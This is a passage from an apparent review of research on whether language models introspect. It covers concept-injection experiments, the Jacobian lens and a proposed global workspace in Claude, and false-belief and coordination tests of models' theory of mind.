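When they only asked whether the model detected an injected thought, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The larger rise described earlier, to 39.9%, came after they added a document to the prompt. The document explained how stored results could carry information about earlier states and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. With the document but no injection, the probability was only 0.8%, so the document can't have worked just by encouraging the model to say "yes".

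The researchers also used the logit lens, which takes the network's final step, converting a vector into token probabilities, and applies it to the vectors in earlier layers. The difference between runs with and without an injection appeared at about layer 48 of 64 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100% after an injection. The difference shrank sharply in the last two or three layers, so a test that uses only the output could miss most of the signal. Gates like those in Gemma might explain the late drop, but nobody has checked whether Qwen has them.

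It isn't clear that the model understood the document's explanation. When asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", with meaningless filler text in place of the document, the model still reached 84% accuracy, where 50% is chance. With the precise question and no document, its accuracy was 50.1%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. These results are hard to explain if the model has a stable ability that good instructions bring out.

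The vague question may also be easier because it doesn't require second-order self-monitoring. Injecting a concept makes it more prominent, so the concept itself could lead the model to answer "yes" without the model representing that the concept is prominent. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that models can report interventions, not that they monitor themselves in a second-order sense.

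### A push towards "yes"

One objection is that an injection may simply make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions to which the answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. But according to Macar and colleagues, Godet found that in Mistral-22B an injection shifted the answer to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" about as much as the answer to the question about injected thoughts. Godet also found, however, that the model could detect injections more often than chance in a task that didn't involve answering yes or no.

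A related objection is that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that favours "yes". Macar and colleagues tested this by subtracting one concept's vector from another's and injecting the result in both directions. If a single direction were responsible, A − B and B − A could not both cause detection, since one would push towards "yes" and the other away from it. Both did in 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, so position along one direction can't be the whole explanation, although it did affect detection. The length of a vector also didn't explain which concepts Gemma detected. This is evidence against the rule that Singh and colleagues imagined, under which a model would report an alteration whenever a vector is too long.

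*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) has the most demanding controls. It tested 821 injected concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected the injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). On simple questions with an obvious "no" answer, there was little sign that injection made the models more likely to say "yes" in general.

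Lederman and Mahowald then asked questions closer to the original, describing the same experiment but asking whether another model had received an injected thought. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" as often as it did when asked about itself, so its "yes" at those layers is no evidence that it detected anything about its own state. At other layers, it answered "yes" more often about itself, and they based most of their later tests on these layers.

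Even there, at one layer and injection strength, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. All such rates at these layers were lower than the rate for the real question. The effect survives the controls, but a raw detection rate from an open model can overstate it considerably. A low false-alarm rate doesn't rule out this bias, because it is measured on trials without an injection, and the bias appears only with one.

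### Detecting that something happened, but not what

Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something unusual has happened but not which concept caused it. On their account, a model names the right concept only because the injection keeps pushing its output towards that word.

When Qwen reported detecting a thought but named the wrong concept, its wrong guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses might be related to it, such as "music" or "guitar" for "violin".

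The timing of the guesses also fits this account. Qwen often answered "yes" or "no" with its first token. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 words when it was at layer 35. Perhaps the injection needs time to overcome the default guess.

In another test, the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before the model began its reply. Detection hardly changed. The model named the concept much less often for injections at layer 50 and above, as they had predicted, but not significantly less or more often for injections at layers 20 to 40. Stored results from the prompt may have continued to push the output towards the word, or the model may have had some access to the content at these layers.

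Pearson-Vogel and colleagues provide the main opposing evidence. They injected one of nine concepts, removed it, and then asked the Qwen model to pick the concept from a shuffled, numbered list, so a tendency to say "death" wouldn't help it choose the right number. With the best prompt, the readout from the model's late layers identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". Overall, the readout recovered about half the information needed to identify the concept perfectly.

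Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising them. If "death" is still active in the stored results, the model may match it to the same word in the list, just as it would if the conversation had mentioned death. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They also note that the model identified concepts best with prompts on which it detected injections no better than chance, which suggests that it can identify a concept without detecting the injection.

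Macar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying Gemma's circuits. Resetting the gates cut detection by about three-quarters, but it reduced the model's success at naming the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2% when the researchers started its reply with a claim to have detected a thought. The evidence therefore favours mostly separate mechanisms for detecting an injection and naming the concept. Lindsey's account allows for this, since he thought the interesting question was how a model notices an injection and found it unsurprising that the model can then name the concept.

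If Lederman and Mahowald are right, the models resemble the people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, in that they do detect that something is happening but make a plausible guess about what it is. They still call this introspection, and a person can likewise feel uneasy without knowing why.

### Injection or any disturbance

Lindsey compared injection trials only with normal ones, so his results can't show whether a model's "yes" reflects "someone altered my activations" or "my state is unusual". Both statements are true on injection trials and false on normal ones. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding a third condition, "gaslight", in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This may put the model in an unusual state without anyone directly altering its activations.

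They ran the test on open models because they had no access to Claude's activations. When the only choices were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms and a substantial detection rate. Both also reported injected thoughts on gaslight trials. This result alone isn't decisive, because a prompt that tells a model it is obsessed with bread arguably does put a thought in its mind, and the model had no better option to choose.

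The researchers therefore added manipulation of the text as a third option, and none of the models could reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their prompt. Llama performed close to chance and chose "activation intervention" far too often, while Qwen3-32B mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three. Qwen2.5-72B hardly ever reported an intervention even with two options, although Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that it could detect interventions when given other prompts.

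A result from *Latent Introspection* supports the same conclusion. In some prompts, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told the Qwen model that they had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept. The model detected the injection about as well as when they described the method correctly, so it apparently couldn't distinguish injection from fine-tuning.

Another test in Lindsey's paper bears on this objection. He injected a concept such as "bread" while a model read an unrelated sentence. One prompt asked the model which word it was thinking about, and another asked it to repeat the sentence. All the Claude models performed well above chance at doing both correctly, so they could keep the injected concept apart from the text. But each prompt specified which of the two to report, so the models didn't have to work out where an unusual state had come from.

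Singh and colleagues' result is also limited evidence against self-monitoring. As they point out, a system could monitor the content of its own states without knowing what caused them. A person can notice a sudden low mood without knowing whether bad news or a drug caused it. Conversely, a model could learn to recognise the typical signature of an injection without any second-order representation. Their test therefore challenges the claim that models detect interventions as such, but it matters less for Lindsey's definition, under which recognising that a thought is unusual is enough.

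The broadest version of the anomaly explanation, on which models report anything odd, also faces counterevidence from an experiment by Lederman and Mahowald. They replaced the model's "Ok." at the start of the conversation with an out-of-place word such as "Bread." With this change but no injection, neither Qwen3-235B nor Llama 3.1 405B ever claimed to detect a thought. However, a single odd word is a much weaker manipulation than a declared obsession, and Singh and colleagues tested different models. Running both manipulations on the same models would show how general the detector is.

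### The explanations that remain

In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of this research and repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models. He also tested how much of the evidence could be explained without introspection. He found the results "fairly messy". He thinks other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, which weakens the case for it, but that no definite conclusion is possible yet.

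His conclusion depends partly on his premise that nobody should assume current training is likely to produce introspection. Someone who thought it likely, perhaps because monitoring its own predictions would help a model predict text, could accept the same results and find them less damaging. Even so, the experiments don't favour introspection over the best rival explanation.

That rival is a first-order anomaly detector, which responds when the activations don't fit the context, without representing them as the model's own states. It explains why models can detect an injection without naming it and why they confuse it with a manipulative prompt. It is also compatible with Gemma's circuit, in which many features, each responding to a particular direction, suppress a shared default. Macar and colleagues describe one form of it, which they credit to Lederman and Mahowald. With "bread" added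 to its activations, a model may assign a low probability to an ordinary conversation because nothing in it is about bread. This could also explain why Qwen so often answered "yes" when asked about another model, since the mismatch would be there whichever model the question was about. According to Macar and colleagues, it accounts for some but not all of the behaviour.

Introspection in a stronger sense remains possible. The best argument for it, which Macar and colleagues attribute to Morris and Plunkett, is that a vector for "bread" is not directly connected to the idea of having received an injection, so something in the network has to turn the vector's presence into a report of an injection. The gates show roughly how this happens in Gemma, but an anomaly detector could also do this.

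None of these experiments shows a model using the signal for anything besides answering the question it was asked. Lindsey's experiment with inserted words comes closest, but even those models were answering a question about what they had meant to say.

The case for introspection is strongest in the models that are hardest to check. Only Anthropic can inject concepts into Claude, and no one has published a three-way test of it. Open models produce similar results, which simpler explanations can largely account for, so Shiller argues that researchers with access to the closed models now have to show that theirs are different.

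## The representations a model can report

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths but then described the schoolbook method instead, so its description apparently drew on little of the actual arithmetic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues investigated which of its representations a model can put into words and how these differ from the rest. Anthropic published the study in July 2026, and most of it concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5.

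The idea comes from a theory of consciousness that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. On this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small "global workspace" that broadcasts it to all of them. People can then describe it, hold it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues looked only for a similar division of labour in Claude, and take no position on whether it has experiences.

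### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens finds the directions in a layer's activations that make the model more likely to output a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. It refines the logit lens, which treats every layer as if it used the same coordinates, by first translating an earlier layer's activations into the final layer's coordinates.

To work out the translation, the researchers ran the model on 1,000 passages. They calculated how a tiny change in the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t would change the final vector at that position and at each later one, t′. They then took the average:

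J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all passages and all positions with t′ ≥ t.

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final vector changes per unit of change in each number of the earlier one. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and finish as the network itself does:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here "norm" rescales the vector, W_U gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a list of tokens ranked by probability.

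The averaging matters most because it makes the lens favour representations that the model could put into words in many situations. A small push along one direction that raises the score for "spider" by 2 in all 1,000 passages has an average effect of 2. A push that does this in only one passage has an average effect of 0.002, which barely affects the lens.

Each token has its own direction, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors could produce any activation at all. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of points that a few of these vectors can reach:

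c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k,

where no coefficient c is negative and k is usually at most 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest such point. It never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations. In roughly the first third of the layers the lens returned mostly noise, and in the last few it simply predicted the next word. In between, it often returned words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

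### Which tasks depend on the J-space

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" vector for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this, a swap changed the answer to fit the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

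Because the lens picks out vectors for their effect on words, the researchers made the comparison fairer by deriving concept vectors without it. They split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder, then tested swaps of each part in two tasks. In the first, the model silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The swap worked if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs. In the second, the model answered two-step questions, and the swap worked if the new answer was the most likely output. The table gives the share of trials in which the swap worked.

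| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space component held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component had by far the larger effect, although it accounted for only 6–7% of the vectors' variance in the first task and roughly 10–15% in the second. The last row suggests that the rest of each vector worked mostly by causing later layers to rebuild the concept in the J-space.

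Other tasks use the same information without the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. Results were similar across eight passages, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task.

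In a second experiment, the character count of a line entered the J-space only when the model was asked for it. To continue a text with fixed line lengths, a model has to track how many characters are in each line. While the model did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

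The researchers also suppressed the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but barely fell on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions. The model still wrote fluently, but its translations, summaries and sonnets were worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

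Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a division between flexible and automatic processing, but the boundary is less clear than that suggests. Trivia questions also fell below Haiku's level, although Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts as something Claude does without the J-space. The researchers admit that they can't predict which tasks will need it. They also suggest that "automatic" processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space, but then it would be true by definition that automatic tasks don't need it.

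### Thinking about one thing while writing another

Lindsey had earlier tested whether Claude models can keep one thing in mind while doing another, by telling them to write a sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them. The models' activations represented aquariums more strongly under the first instruction.

The Jacobian lens gives a more detailed view. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange", along with words such as "thoughts" and "imagine". When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". The model wrote only the sentence about the painting.

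This may not be deliberate control, because in a further test, merely mentioning a concept in the prompt, with no instruction to think about it, put it in the J-space on most trials. Instructing the model to concentrate on the concept added only a little. Telling the model not to think about it left it there about as often as a mention did, which resembles the difficulty people have when told not to think about a white bear. The better evidence of control is that telling the model the concept was irrelevant to the task reduced its presence well below the level that a mention produced, in every model tested.

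*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes another experiment, on control over words. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early part of the workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid the name. The model therefore needed an active representation of France to avoid saying "France". Although the model used this representation to control its response, the representation was still about a country.

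### Signs of self-monitoring

Most of these results show that a representation is available for report and reasoning, which is different from self-monitoring. The "Spanish" representation is about a passage and the "spider" representation is about an animal, so both are first-order, no matter how many parts of the network use them.

The researchers' version of concept injection also tests availability. They added a J-lens vector such as "lightning" while the model read the question, and the model named the concept in most trials. But they had written the start of its reply, which claimed to have detected a thought, so the model only had to identify the concept, not notice the injection. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant", much as Qwen's default guess was "apple". The lens had shown "elephant" while the model was reading the prompt, so the default guess may also reflect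 something active in the network.

A more direct sign of self-monitoring comes from a test with 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A post-trained model and its base model each copied a sentence while instructed not to think about a concept. The concept nearly always appeared in the J-space anyway. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" also appeared there on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. These words never appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

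Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this a trace of metacognition. If the network represents its failure to suppress a thought, the signal is about its own state. The failure can't be seen in the output, because the model copied the sentence perfectly every time. Anthropic's summary also suggests that Claude recognises its own lapse. However, the researchers say they haven't shown that the failure, rather than the instruction itself, causes the words. Suppression almost never succeeded, so they had hardly any successes to compare with the failures. Removing the concept's vector while the model copies the sentence would be one way to settle this. "Damn" should disappear too if it reflects a lapse, but stay if it is only a reaction to the instruction.

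Another result suggests monitoring without control. The researchers found out which of two options Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap, and then wrote the other option into its reply. The word "BUT" appeared in the lens far more strongly than it did in the base model or when the inserted text was a factual error or a choice out of character for someone else. Yet in 88% of cases the model then argued for the option it had rejected, whereas it argued for the inserted factual errors and out-of-character choices only 3% of the time. This looks like Nelson and Narens's spylike mechanism, which has information but can't act on it. A simpler explanation is that the inserted option conflicted with a stored preference, and "but" usually follows a conflict. That explanation wouldn't require the network to represent the preference as its own.

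Two further results are weaker evidence. When the model played a character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" appeared at the start of its turn, but anyone reading the instructions would know the character was fictional. Suppressing the J-space made the model's descriptions of its own experience flat and mechanical, but it did the same to descriptions of an imagined person waiting for bad news, so the effect wasn't specific to self-reports.

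### Outside opinions and a replication

Anthropic shared drafts with several outside experts and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda, one of these experts, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives access to part of it. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, partly because it can only identify concepts that have their own token, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". He thinks these errors matter more when researchers alter activations than when they only read them. He offers no strong opinion on whether the working memory resembles a global workspace.

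Nanda also considered a simpler explanation of the two-step results. The vector for "France" may overlap with the one for "Paris", perhaps because both contain a general "Frenchness". Swapping the country would then amount to swapping the answer, and both swaps should work at the same depth in the network. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer by about 17% of the network's depth, which counts against this explanation.

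It did better in a replication that Nanda carried out with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. There, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to separate the two. The other tests had mixed results:

- Swapping J-lens vectors had a weak effect, in the expected direction, on what the model reported.
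- Instructions to think about a concept had moderate success.
- The lens recovered intermediate concepts in translation and in misspelled text.
- The tests on planning rhymes and on arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the set-up or because Qwen is a weaker model.

*J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* concerns a much smaller model from 2019. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether small models have a workspace, so the replication may have failed because of the model rather than the lens.

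A new finding from the replication was that the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" on ambiguous sentences. Qwen normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but when the researchers pushed its activations away from these tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. A signal that a sentence is unclear, followed by an effort to interpret it, would be a simple loop of monitoring and control. But the ambiguity is in the sentence rather than in the model's own processing, and the tokens may only accompany the effort to interpret it, without causing it. Nanda calls the result preliminary and notes that it is hard to rule out that pushing the activations in this way just damages the model.

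Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long examined the evidence for a workspace. They distinguish a privileged set of representations, which a model can report and use flexibly, from a stream, in which shared mechanisms connect those representations and earlier contents shape later ones. A full workspace would also link specialised modules and broadcast its contents to all of them. Butlin and colleagues accept the set, see signs of a stream but aren't convinced of it, and point out that nobody has shown that Claude has such modules. They also argue that the wide influence of J-lens vectors is partly to be expected, since the lens selects directions that can affect later output. The privileged set may be enough for metacognition, because a model could report on its own states from a loose collection of accessible representations if some of them were about those states.

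### What Dehaene and Naccache asked for

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of the workspace theory, were the most enthusiastic commentators. They see close parallels between Claude and the human brain. In both, the workspace holds a limited number of contents that can be reported and used for many purposes, and routine processing goes on without them. But they list several features of the human workspace that are missing in Claude or only partly established.

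One property of a workspace is all-or-none entry. As a faint image becomes clearer, activity in the human brain jumps abruptly when the person becomes aware of it. After Dehaene and Naccache asked for evidence of a similar jump in the model, the Anthropic researchers replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' input vectors, (1 − α)e_B + αe_A, and gradually raised α from 0 to 1. In early layers, the activations shifted smoothly from one country to the other. From about 38% of the way through the network, where the workspace layers begin, they stayed close to one country and then switched sharply. However, the activations as a whole switched only somewhat less quickly than the J-space, so the sharp switch may be a general property of the middle layers.

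The capacity of the J-space is also uncertain. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory, but many of these vectors represent near-synonyms. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any time, and one or two in any single layer.

The human workspace also depends on recurrent activity, which sustains a thought without new input. A transformer has no such loop within a single pass, although Dehaene and Naccache accept that its many layers, and the text it feeds back to itself, might partly make up for this. Claude also has no lasting memory of events, because a conversation doesn't change its weights, so they think it probably lacks any sense of a continuous self.

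In 2017, Dehaene and two colleagues named global availability and self-monitoring as the two requirements for a conscious machine. Dehaene and Naccache think that the J-space meets the first requirement but shows only preliminary signs of self-monitoring. Their most important request for the study of metacognition is to find out whether the J-space encodes the model's confidence, its errors, and the limits of its knowledge. The only evidence offered in reply was the "damn" result, which at best concerns errors.

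The missing test for the question about the organ builder would check whether a word such as "unknown" appears in the J-space before the model answers "I don't know", and whether swapping it for "known" changes both the answer and the model's stated confidence. There is some reason to expect a negative result. In Gemma, the unfamiliar-name direction that Ferrando and colleagues found affected refusals much more than it affected the model's reports of whether it knew a name. In Claude, the count of characters in a line similarly guides the line break without entering the J-space. But Claude moves that count into the J-space when asked for it, and it might do the same with a signal that a fact is missing.

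## Tests of whether models represent what others believe

To test whether a model monitors itself, researchers must first find out what state it is in, which is often the hardest part. Theory-of-mind tests avoid this difficulty because the experimenter writes the story and decides what each character knows. The results are also relevant to Carruthers's view that self-knowledge and theory of mind depend on the same kind of inference.

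### A bag of popcorn

A false-belief task tests whether someone can identify another person's mistaken belief. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. The right answer to "What does Sam think the bag contains?" is chocolate, even though the reader knows it contains popcorn. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced tasks of this kind in 1983, with a story about an object that someone moves while its owner is away. Children usually begin to pass them between the ages of four and six.

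A language model could answer correctly without considering what Sam knows. Stories like this are common in training text, and the answer usually matches the misleading label. Ullman (2023) therefore made small changes that removed the false belief. In one version the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that GPT-3.5 passed many original tasks but failed to recognise that the belief was different in the altered versions. A reader needs both versions to tell the possible methods apart:

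| Method | Opaque bag | Transparent bag |
|---|---|---|
| Report what is in the bag | Popcorn (wrong) | Popcorn (right) |
| Repeat the label | Chocolate (right) | Chocolate (wrong) |
| Work out what Sam can see | Chocolate (right) | Popcorn (right) |

Pi and colleagues (2025) traced many of the errors on Ullman's tasks to gaps in the models' knowledge of the physical world. A model that has learned only from text may not work out that people can see through a transparent bag, even if it could reason correctly from what Sam sees to what she believes. When the researchers added a sentence spelling out such implications, many of the errors disappeared. But the added sentence also removes part of the test, because knowing what someone believes depends largely on working out what they can see.

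### The early dispute

In the first well-known attempt at machine theory of mind, in 2018, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network that used no language. It watched simple agents move around a grid and predicted what they would do next. They reported that it passed a version of the false-belief test, predicting that an agent would act on outdated information about where things were. Language models were more surprising because, unlike this network, they had not been trained specifically to model other agents.

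Kosinski argued in 2023 that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning to predict text. For the published version of his study, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children. Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with people on a wider set of established tests, and found that GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony. Critics replied that many of these older tests were probably in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on a test that Chen and colleagues wrote from scratch.

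A model could solve most of Kosinski's tasks, despite their new wording, if it had learned the general pattern that a character who leaves the room will look for an object where it used to be. Sclar and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates stories by varying who enters, leaves, speaks and moves things, and searches for the ones that models get wrong. On these stories, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to as little as 9% and Llama 3.1 70B's to 0%. These figures don't represent typical accuracy, because the program selected the stories for their difficulty. Strachan and colleagues found that adults also sometimes failed altered tasks, so failing one doesn't by itself show a lack of theory of mind.

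### The same questions in 2026

Strong models now find the standard false-belief question easy. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) asked six models what a character believed was in a container after someone had secretly changed its contents. The models had to answer in one word, without written reasoning. Five of the six, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were right every time, and the average was 99.7%. The older GPT-4o mini scored 16%. Whenever it was wrong, it named what was really in the container, which is also the mistake young children typically make.

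Models still get many higher-order questions wrong, meaning questions about what one person thinks about another's mind. *Beyond Belief Nesting* tested models on 1,800 of these in September 2026. When prompted to reason step by step, without extended thinking, GPT-6 Sol scored 59.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.1%. A prompting method called HopTrace raised their scores to 71.2% and 70.4%. It helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro even more, raising its score from 45.6% to 72.3%. This suggests that the models had some of the necessary ability but did not apply it without help.

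Models also have difficulty remembering what someone used to believe. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) tested six models on this in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*. In one conversation, a customer called Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns that it needs 24 hours' notice. The models reliably identified what Alex believed after the correction, but were much worse at identifying what he believed before it. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to the way recent information interferes with older memories in people. The pattern held for small and large models, but all six are old by current standards, and the largest Llama among them has 70 billion parameters. The result is still useful because the standard false-belief task doesn't test this ability. In that task, the character never learns that she was wrong, so the reader has to track only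 one of her beliefs.

### From answering questions to acting

Someone who can say what another person believes may still fail to act sensibly on it. Riemer and colleagues distinguish "literal" theory of mind, predicting what others think and do, from "functional" theory of mind, using those predictions to make good decisions. They argue that most tests of language models measure only literal theory of mind.

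Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the false-belief task by giving the model a belief to produce and letting it choose the events. In one example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. A good plan brings Olivia and the laptop to the break room, sends Olivia to the cafeteria, and only then moves the laptop to reception. If the model moves the laptop while Olivia is watching, the plan fails.

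There were 600 tasks, of which 440 required at least one false belief. Some required one character to be wrong about what another believed, and some combined three goals. Forty people did 15 tasks each. The models also read finished stories in which the same goals had come about and answered questions about them, passing only if they got every question right. These are the pass rates on the 440 tasks, calculated from the researchers' results:

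| | Producing the beliefs | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| People | 54.8% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7.3% |

Results for three of the models support Riemer's complaint. These models answered the questions at least as well as GPT-5 did but produced the right beliefs in fewer than half of the tasks. GPT-5 showed no such gap. Its success at one version only weakly predicted its success at the other, since it produced the right beliefs in 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and in 73% of those whose questions it had failed. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at problems posed as planning. It may also matter that a planner can choose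 the simplest story that meets the goal, whereas a reader has to follow a story that a program wrote.

The human figure is a rough baseline. People did unexpectedly badly in a text-only pilot, so the researchers gave them a version in which they could drag characters and objects between rooms, while the models worked from text. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed two practice tasks. The underlying problems were identical across settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception, but GPT-5's success varied more between settings than people's did. If GPT-5 had a general method for tracking beliefs, the setting should have made little difference.

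### Coordinating without a word

In a game designed by Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words. They win only if they pick the same word without communicating. People in this position look for a Schelling point, an option that stands out to both sides, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose that one player is a tailor, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The expected choice depends on what the players know:

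- **Both know each other's profession.** They should choose "stitches", which relates to both.
- **Only the tailor knows the other's profession.** They should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor should anticipate this.
- **Neither knows the other's profession.** They should choose "bicycle", which relates to neither.

Fourteen models played ten such scenarios with three different prompts. Players choosing at random would agree on the expected word about 6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on it nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. Most of the others, which were smaller, agreed only 20–30% of the time when just one player knew. When neither knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled and nearly all the other models failed without a prompt to think about the other player's knowledge. Most of these reached 10–30% with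 that prompt.

The condition in which only one player knows about the other is the most informative. Most failures there came from the informed player, who chose "fabric" or "stitches" as though the surgeon also knew about the tailor. The condition in which neither player knows about the other is harder to interpret. The tailor sees two words unrelated to tailoring, "scalpel" and "bicycle", and the instructions don't explain how the words were chosen. People might not settle on "bicycle", and Rocca and colleagues haven't yet tested human players. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have helped it find the intended answers.

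In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play games with many rounds. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The people and models always played the employee, against an algorithm that adapted to what the employee was likely to expect. People averaged 0.545 points a round, not significantly different from GPT-5's 0.533. GPT-4.1 averaged only 0.371 because it shirked about 95% of the time, but when prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing, it averaged 0.556. Like the results on higher-order questions, this suggests that a model can have an ability and not use it until prompted to.

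At rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 beat the human average against all three levels of opponent. It did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. The comparison favours GPT-5, since people had three seconds to choose and GPT-5 could reason first. A player can also beat an algorithm by noticing a pattern in its moves, without attributing any beliefs to it. Sohail and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by fitting models of different strategies to the choices. In the inspection game, GPT-5's choices best fit a strategy that accounts for how a player's own moves affect the opponent's expectations. But simulations of that strategy switched between working and shirking less often than GPT-5 did (43% of rounds against 53%), so the strategy only partly describes how GPT-5 played.

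### Knowing what you have missed

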